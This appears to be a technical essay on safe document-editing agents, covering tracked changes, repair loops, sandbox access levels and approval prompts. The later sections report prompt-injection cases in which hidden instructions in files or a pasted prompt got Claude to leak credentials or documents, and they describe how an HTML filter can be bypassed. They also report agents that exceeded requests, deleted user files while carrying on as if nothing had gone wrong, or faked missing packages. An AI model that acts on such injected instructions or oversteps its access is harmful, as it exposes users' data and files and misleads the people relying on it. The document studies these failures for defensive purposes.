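Word's tracked changes let a person reverse each edit separately. Anthropic instructs Claude to mark only the words that change. To change "30 days" to "60 days", for example, Claude marks "30" as deleted and "60" as inserted.

Small edits to Word files are harder than they sound. Word often stores one sentence as several pieces, for instance when a spelling marker falls in the middle, so a phrase visible on the page may not be continuous text in the file. The later instructions have Claude run a script that joins neighbouring pieces with identical formatting before it edits. Deleting a whole paragraph also requires marking the end of the paragraph as deleted, because otherwise accepting the change can leave an empty bullet.

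The later version adds a check that compares the edited file with the original and reports any text that changed without a tracking mark. Anthropic warns that such changes are easy to make by accident and don't show when someone views the document with all changes accepted. A service could reject any file in which the check finds an unmarked change.

Tracked changes are useful only if somebody reads them. A manager who opens a report with 200 tracked changes may accept them all at once. Small repairs make review easier, and a service could also separate changes to words and numbers from changes to formatting. For LaTeX or HTML, a line-by-line comparison of the source shows edits in much the same way as tracked changes.

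### Leaving the other slides alone

In a slide deck, each slide is a natural boundary for an edit. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ACE*, compared their slide editor with Claude Code working on decks in HTML. Claude Code's instructions required slides outside the request to stay byte-identical, with every stored character unchanged.

The instruction alone doesn't guarantee this, but a program can test it, without a model or a threshold, by comparing each slide before and after the edit. An edit that changed a single digit on a slide meant to stay the same would fail, whereas that change could count as immaterial under TeXFix-Bench's text score.

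A slide can look different after an edit even if its own code is byte-identical. If all the slides share a style sheet, changing the font size there affects every slide. The service also has to determine which slides the request covers. "Change the chart on slide 4" is clear, but "make the deck more consistent" could involve all of them. Comparing page images from before and after the edit can help find accidental changes in appearance.

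ACE protects a deck by keeping earlier versions. It edits slides with ready-made commands, such as one that creates a chart. After each round, a judge model reads a list of everything the edit added, removed or modified, and scores from 0 to 5 how well the result follows the request. The loop ends when the score is at least 4 or after three rounds. Otherwise, the judge's criticism becomes the instruction for the next round.

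More rounds did not always help. On 53 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 35 decks reached a score of 4 in the first round. Of the 18 that went on to more rounds, 13 improved, two stayed the same and three got worse. Jang and colleagues therefore added a rule that returns the earlier version whenever the judge's score falls. On these tasks, the rule reversed all three declines and raised the average score from 4.45 to 4.49. The gain is small because few decks got worse.

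Their rule compares scores, so it can return a deck that never reached the passing score of 4. It also depends on the judge noticing the damage. In a blind study with 26 raters, the judge agreed with the majority on 80% of the comparisons where both had a preference about which deck followed the request better. That is good enough for choosing between two designs, but catching a wrong sales figure requires an exact comparison with the source. A system can first reject any version with a wrong number and then choose the best-looking one that remains.

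### Referring a question to the author

Sometimes no edit is safe, because the system lacks the information it needs. Wang, An and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *PaperJury*, a system that reviews and revises computer science papers before submission. It drops complaints that are wrong, fixes problems that it can fix safely, and refers the rest to the author.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, one table claims the best result on a test, but a table three pages later shows a higher number for a competing method. A model could make the tables agree by changing either number or by softening the claim. But only the authors can find out which number is right, and they may have to rerun the experiment.

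PaperJury also limits the edits it makes itself. Before any revision, it records the paper's central claims. Later edits may improve a claim's wording or support but not change the claim itself. Ordinary program code checks that each edit stays in its intended place and that cross-references still work, and the system also checks that the paper compiles. A model also reviews the meaning of riskier edits. PaperJury logs each edit it applies so that it can reverse the edit if a later check fails. It then reviews the new version from the beginning, in case a repair has introduced another problem.

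Experts examined the edits that three systems made to 12 papers.

| System | Edits applied | Unsafe edits | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model rewrites the paper once | 254 | 61 | 24.0% |
| A model reviews and revises, and decides when to stop | 172 | 19 | 11.0% |
| PaperJury | 161 | 4 | 2.5% |

PaperJury's checks blocked 17.0% of the edits its models proposed, compared with 3.4% for the second system. Wang and colleagues also ran PaperJury on six of the papers with some of its components removed. The share of unsafe edits was 2.9% for the full system, 11.2% without the record of claims and 18.1% without the checks on each edit. The exact rates are uncertain with only six papers, but the differences are large enough to suggest that the checks prevented many unsafe edits.

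Deciding which problems to refer was harder than making the edits safe. The experts could not judge eight of the 51 sampled referrals, and they agreed with 86% of the rest. Most disagreements were about whether a machine could have fixed the problem.

The full process took about two and a half hours and 6.8 million tokens per paper, which would be far too much for a one-page sales report. Asking a question takes little time and few tokens. If the manager's table had one column called "West" and another called "West revised", both containing figures, the system could ask which to use instead of guessing. Having the option to ask may also reduce error masking, as it reduced cheating in *ImpossibleBench*.

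### Checking after the last repair

A check applies only to the version of the file that was checked. Any later change, including a repair, may invalidate the result, so PaperFit recompiles and inspects the whole paper after every edit.

Web pages show why the order matters for safety. Suppose that a service removes scripts from a generated page before showing it to the user:

1. A filter reads the HTML, builds a tree of the page's elements and removes any scripts.
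2. The filter writes the tree out as HTML again.
3. The user's browser reads that HTML and builds its own tree.

The browser's tree can differ from the filter's because browsers repair faulty HTML as they read it. For example, HTML doesn't allow a `<div>` inside a paragraph. If the filter's tree has one there, the browser ends the paragraph where the `<div>` begins and places the `<div>` after it. The HTML standard warns that writing out a tree as HTML and reading it back may not produce the same tree.

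The difference usually affects only the layout, but it can also move text from a place where the browser would display it to a place where the browser runs it as code. An attacker can write a page that has no script in the filter's tree but a working script in the browser's.

A separate repair step can create the same danger. Suppose a script tag has a stray character in the middle of its name. The filter passes the page because an unknown tag is harmless. A tidying program then removes the character, and the tag becomes a working script. If the tidying program had run first, the filter would have caught the script.

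Harmless mistakes can slip through in a similar way. The instructions for the HTML slides in the ACE comparison warn about adding a style without a semicolon before it:

```
color: black font-style: italic
```

The browser reads the whole line as one invalid colour setting and ignores it, so the text appears without the colour or the italics. According to Jang and colleagues, losing italics like this was the most common failure. A simple check that searches the source for the word "italic" would still pass, but testing the page in a browser would reveal the problem.

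The two versions of Anthropic's Word instructions also validate the document at different points. In the earlier version, a script validates and repairs the XML, then condenses it and builds the Word file. In the later version, Claude builds the file first and then validates it. The later order is better because validation can also catch damage from building the file. If automatic repair then changes the file, the system should validate it again.

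Like PowerPoint, Word may make further repairs when the reader opens the file. SpecterOps, a security company whose Ghostwriter software produces Word reports, warns in *troubleshooting word templates* that these repairs can turn paragraphs into headings in the table of contents or make content disappear. The service cannot check the document after that, so it needs to deliver a file that Word won't try to repair.

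A safe order for any format is:

1. Finish all the repairs, including automatic ones.
2. Build the final file.
3. Run the render check, the content check and the safety check on that file.
4. If a check fails, or if one of them changes the file, repeat all three on the new version.
5. Deliver exactly the file that passed, without any further processing.

After each repair, the system should rerun every check, not only the one that failed. If the sales report is a web page that draws its bars with JavaScript, the safety filter may remove the script. The page then passes the safety check but has no chart, which only a second content check would detect. The repair loop might then put the script back, so the number of these rounds needs a limit too. When the system reaches the limit, it should return the last version that passed every check or, if there isn't one, tell the manager that the chart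 and the safety rules conflict.

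## How much access to give the agent

Some repairs need more than an error message. The model has to know the manager's column names to correct "Wset", and it may have to download a charting package if one is missing. Each extra permission makes more repairs possible, but the model could also misuse it by running a mistaken command or following an instruction hidden in a file.

### Six levels of access

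Each row of the table broadly adds to the rows above it.

| Access | Faults the agent can now find or repair | What can now go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No execution | Mistakes visible in the source, such as an unmatched brace | Nothing on the service's machines, though the reader's software may still load a remote image |
| Fixed renderer | Descriptions that break the format's rules, such as an unknown type of chart | Whatever the renderer's components can do, such as loading a picture from an address the model supplies |
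| Render-only sandbox | Compile errors, crashes and faults visible on the page | Reading files in the sandbox, using up its resources, hiding data in the document |
| General code with preinstalled packages | Wrong totals, input files in odd formats, broken links inside an office file | Changing working files, or any checks stored beside them |
| Network access or package installation | Missing packages and fonts, out-of-date figures | Sending data out, installing a malicious package, acting on live websites |
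| The user's own machine | Faults that depend on the user's fonts, templates or copy of PowerPoint | Overwriting or deleting personal files, using the user's accounts |

A render-only sandbox runs the document's source and returns the log and the page images. For the sales report, the agent would see Python's error about "Wset", but might have to guess the correct column name. An agent that can run general code can list the column names before making the repair. Afterward, it can add up the table and compare the sum with the 410 on the page. General code access helps less when the document is a Python script, because the script could print the column names to the log.

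Running a document finds faults that are easy to miss in its code. *WebUIProof* (2026) used a software agent to build and operate web pages generated by eight commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both from 2025). Claude Sonnet 4 did best, but 30% of its general web pages failed to build. All of its 3D simulations built, so a system that only built them would have accepted every one, yet the model scored only 40% on them, with partial success counting as half.

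More access doesn't guarantee a better document, though. In DELEGATE-52, giving models tools slightly lowered their scores.

### Declarative descriptions and free-form code

A *declarative description* states what a page should contain, and a program written in advance draws it. An invented description of the sales chart could look like this:

```
{ "type": "bar_chart",
  "source": "regional_sales.csv",
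  "columns": ["North", "South", "East", "Wset"] }
```

The renderer looks up each column and reports that "Wset" doesn't exist. The description contains no commands, so the model can't use it to start a program or set West to zero with a *try* block. But the model can still delete "Wset" from the list, leaving a chart with three bars. A fixed renderer therefore prevents most side effects but not error masking.

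Google's *Introducing A2UI* argues for this approach on security grounds. A2UI is an open format in which an agent's reply lists interface components, such as cards, buttons and text fields. The application that displays the reply keeps a catalogue of approved components, and the agent can request only those. *Portal UX Agent* (2025) describes a similar system that rejects or repairs any interface description that breaks the rules and draws only components that people have vetted.

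The catalogue also limits what the model can make. If the manager asks for a map of the regions and the catalogue has no map, the model has to offer something else. Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generative UI* for letting the model write the whole page. Ignoring generation time, people overwhelmingly preferred these pages to ordinary Markdown answers. However, that result doesn't show whether people would prefer them to pages built from a catalogue.

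### Testing the two formats

Developers often expect a declarative description to be cheaper, faster and more reliable than a web page because it is shorter. Earlier evidence for this was indirect. For example, *Macaron-V1* (2026) reported that code limited to certain components used fewer tokens than raw HTML, but it did not control for quality.

Huang (2026), in *Shorter Is Not Cheaper*, tested the expectation on animated explanations of ideas such as projectile motion and binary search. Huang designed a declarative format, ExplainSpec, in which the model lists the starting values, animation steps and shapes to draw. A fixed program of about 600 lines checks the description and plays it. The alternative was for the model to write a self-contained page in HTML and JavaScript.

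Three Claude models answered 20 requests in both formats, three times each, for 360 jobs. Both prompts gave the same task and the same two worked examples, written in the format the model had to use. The models had no tools. A model could try once to repair an invalid explanation, using the errors a developer would see but not the results of the content tests.

An explanation was valid if it passed the render check, which required it to load without an uncaught error and let the test program move through the animation, change its settings and read its values. The content check then compared the values with the right answers at two or three settings. Huang repeated the study with Qwen3-14B, an open model that ran on one consumer graphics card.

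| Model | Format | Valid at first | Valid after one repair | Correct after repair | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Web page | 100% | 100% | 100% | 21.1 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Description | 88% | 100% | 95% | 20.7 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Web page | 100% | 100% | 95% | 13.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Description | 95% | 100% | 90% | 18.4 s |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Web page | 100% | 100% | 93% | 21.6 s |
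| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Description | 85% | 97% | 83% | 28.0 s |
| Qwen3-14B | Web page | 85% | 95% | 62% | 103.7 s |
| Qwen3-14B | Description | 13% | 33% | 17% | 95.0 s |

All 180 web pages from the Claude models were valid at the first attempt, while 19 of their 180 descriptions needed repair. After repair, web pages were also correct slightly more often, but those differences could be due to chance. Most tasks were easy enough that every attempt succeeded in both formats. The gap for Qwen3-14B, 62% against 17%, is unlikely to be due to chance.

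The descriptions were 25% to 48% shorter than the web pages, but no model produced them significantly faster. Opus and Sonnet reasoned much more before writing a description. Opus reasoned first in 51 of 60 description jobs, compared with 9 of 60 web page jobs. Qwen3-14B reasoned at length for both formats, so a shorter answer saved little time. With reasoning turned off, it produced descriptions faster than web pages, at 18 seconds against 29, but only 3% of the descriptions were correct. Including repairs, descriptions cost more than web pages for all three Claude models.

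In many of the faulty descriptions, the models had written code that JavaScript allows but ExplainSpec doesn't. ExplainSpec's formulas look like JavaScript but follow different rules. Huang recommends that designers of such formats copy JavaScript's behaviour wherever they copy its appearance.

### A test program that hid errors

In Huang's study, the renderer itself can also mask errors. If ExplainSpec's program hits a fault while computing or drawing a frame, it catches the error and continues. A web page with the same fault reports the error, so the test program marks the page invalid and sends it for repair.

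Five descriptions of how a computer looks up a website's address contained a kind of lookup that ExplainSpec doesn't support. The test program accepted all five, although three had empty values where the explanation's data should have been and two were missing the arrows that represented messages.

Huang found this after the main run, corrected the test program and checked all 379 explanations again. The five faulty ones passed after the model repaired them, and the others gave the same results as before. The share of correct descriptions rose from 95% to 97% for Opus and from 90% to 93% for Sonnet, which didn't change the conclusions. A fixed renderer in a document service should likewise report an error instead of drawing whatever it can.

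### Models trained on the format

Huang did not test security, which is Google's main argument for A2UI. The study is weak evidence about models trained on a declarative format, because ExplainSpec was new and the models learned it only from the prompt. They had seen far more JavaScript, and they could adapt the code for the controls in their HTML examples. An animation that recalculates itself is also harder to express as data than a memo with a table.

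*Fine-tuning*, or further training on a particular task, can remove much of the disadvantage. Huang cites a 2026 study in which Yingxiang Yang and colleagues tested small models on writing A2UI. Before fine-tuning, a 2-billion-parameter model produced valid A2UI for 3% of requests, and a 4-billion-parameter model did so for 62%. A fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model came close to the quality of a leading model at a fraction of the cost.

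*Macaron-A2UI* reports a similar benefit for larger models, with 30, 235 and 754 billion parameters. The best scored 75.6 on A2UI-Bench without explicit hints about the format's rules, higher than any of the leading general models in the comparison, even though those received the full rules. Macaron-A2UI's developers also built the benchmark. Their result shows that training helps a model write A2UI, but not that A2UI produces better pages than HTML.

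A service that invents its own format and uses a general model should therefore expect more invalid output than with HTML. If the service can train its model, or needs only a few simple components, it may get the security of a fixed renderer while losing less reliability.

### Agents on the user's own machine

At the other end of the scale, an agent can work directly on the user's computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, of which 207 involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Among those 207, 44% involved writing to files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets such as passwords. The harm reached beyond the project folder in 42% of cases. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because "~" means the home folder on the command line.

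The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the reports that described its reaction. The damage was permanent in 40% of the reports that described recovery. People are more likely to report dramatic failures, so these figures don't show how often agents damage files.

A sandbox that is too strict can also lead users to give an agent too much access. Zhong and colleagues found that sandboxes blocked ordinary work, such as building projects and running tests. Some products then offered to rerun the failed command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to turn the sandbox off.

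The researchers' alternative, YoloFS, applies rollback to the user's files. It holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and it shows the agent which files each command changed. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful effects. In the other three, the changes stayed in the separate area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. Rollback can't take back information that the agent has already sent to someone, such as a password.

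Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop product for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only the user's chosen workspace folder and a settings folder, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Cowork can make a folder read-only, let the agent change files in it, or let the agent change files but not delete them. An agent that fills in a company template needs only this kind of limited access.

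### Approval prompts

Many agents ask the user for permission before running a command. This protects the user only if they read and understand the request. Most requests in current products show just the raw command on one line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A sales manager who sees `python build_report.py` can't tell whether the script only draws a chart or also reads a private file.

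People also pay less attention to permission prompts as they see more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Once per session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people using their own files. Anthropic published the study to support a change in its own product.

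Data from ordinary use also suggests approval fatigue. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of the commands are probably safe, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the prompts turned off. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to read plans more critically than commands. For documents, asking "Should the report use West or West revised?" is therefore probably more useful than asking for permission to run a script.

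*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that users may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working, rather than because they trust it. A system that uses past approvals to grant future permissions could therefore allow more than the user wants. Several participants had also seen agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked. A permission prompt would not prevent this.

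Claude Code's *auto mode* replaces most prompts with a second model that reviews each risky action. Auto mode blocked 89% of the commands in the experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a harder test, in which the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real actions where Claude had gone beyond the user's request. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless real actions.

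Automatic review is therefore better than review by a tired user, but it still lets some harmful actions through. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review for high-stakes systems.

### Network restrictions

A firm limit on what the agent can reach also reduces permission prompts. Claude Code's sandbox blocks the network by default and lets commands write only inside the workspace. Anthropic found that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. The figure covers the file and network limits together, so it doesn't show how much either contributed.

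Some models are now harder to hijack through hidden instructions. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time in a similar mode of OpenAI's Codex, and 19.03% of the time when the model had full access.

But an attacker can also trick the user into giving the harmful instruction. In a February 2026 exercise that Anthropic describes, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt contained ordinary setup steps and an instruction to read a file of login details and send it to an outside server. Claude followed that instruction in 24 of 25 attempts. The request came from the user, so it didn't look like an attack. Either blocking the outside server or keeping the file out of Claude's reach would have stopped the leak.

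Claude Cowork's list of approved sites had the same weakness as the list in EchoLeak. It included Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs, and security researchers showed that a file with hidden instructions could make Claude upload the user's documents to the attacker's account on those servers. Anthropic then changed the product to accept only requests carrying the session's own key. Anthropic warns that an agent with any outbound access can leak whatever data it can read.

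These measurements don't show how many documents fail because the network is off. A script that needs a missing package will fail, and the agents in Matter's experiments often wrote fake replacements for packages they couldn't get. Preinstalling common packages avoids many of these failures. For the rest, the agent should report which package it needs, and the operator can check the package and add it to the sandbox's image.

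### Choosing the access for three documents

| Document | Access | Network | What a person reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal memo | Fixed renderer, or a render-only sandbox if needed | Off | The finished memo |
| Report from untrusted files | General code in a new sandbox | Off | The figures and where they came from |
| Regulated filing | Fixed renderer with a locked template | Off | Every change and the final file |

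**An internal memo.** Suppose the manager wants a two-page memo about the sales results, with headings, four paragraphs and a small table. A fixed renderer can draw all of this, so the model doesn't need to run code. Markdown is a good format because models already write it well, and Huang's results suggest avoiding a new format that the model must learn from its prompt. The service should turn off remote images and raw HTML in the Markdown converter. If the manager then asks for an unusual chart, the service can run a script in a render-only sandbox that contains only the sales table. The manager knows the results and will read the memo before sending it, so mistakes are fairly easy to catch and correct.

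**A report built from untrusted files.** Suppose the manager uploads 30 price lists from suppliers and asks for a comparison. The files use different layouts, and some are scanned pages. A fixed renderer can't read them, so the agent needs to run general code to open them and test different ways of extracting the prices. Any file could contain hidden instructions, so the sandbox should be as strict as the one for the sales script.

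The service can reduce the risk further by reading each supplier's file in a separate sandbox that returns only product codes, prices and dates. Ordinary code checks that each value has the right form, and another sandbox builds the report from the checked values. A hidden instruction in one price list then can't reach the other suppliers' files or the step that writes the report. It could still make the agent return a wrong price, so the report should link each price to its place in the original file.

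If the comparison needs an exchange rate, a separate program can fetch it and add it to the sandbox as a read-only file. The service should also remove active content and remote images from the finished report.

Suppose a company has to file annual figures in a layout that a regulator prescribes. A changed number or sentence could do more harm than a failed build, so the agent gets less access than it had for the price lists. A program copies the figures directly from the accounting records into a locked template. The model can draft the explanatory text, but it can't edit the figures, the template or the checks.

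If the filing fails to render, the model can explain the error and suggest an edit, but a person decides whether to apply it. This is slower than automatic repair, and a missing brace may have to wait until someone is available. An agent can still help check the filing by running general code in a separate sandbox, with a read-only copy of the filing and the records, to recalculate totals and look for contradictions. It returns a list of possible problems, and the person responsible for the filing compares each one with the records before changing anything.
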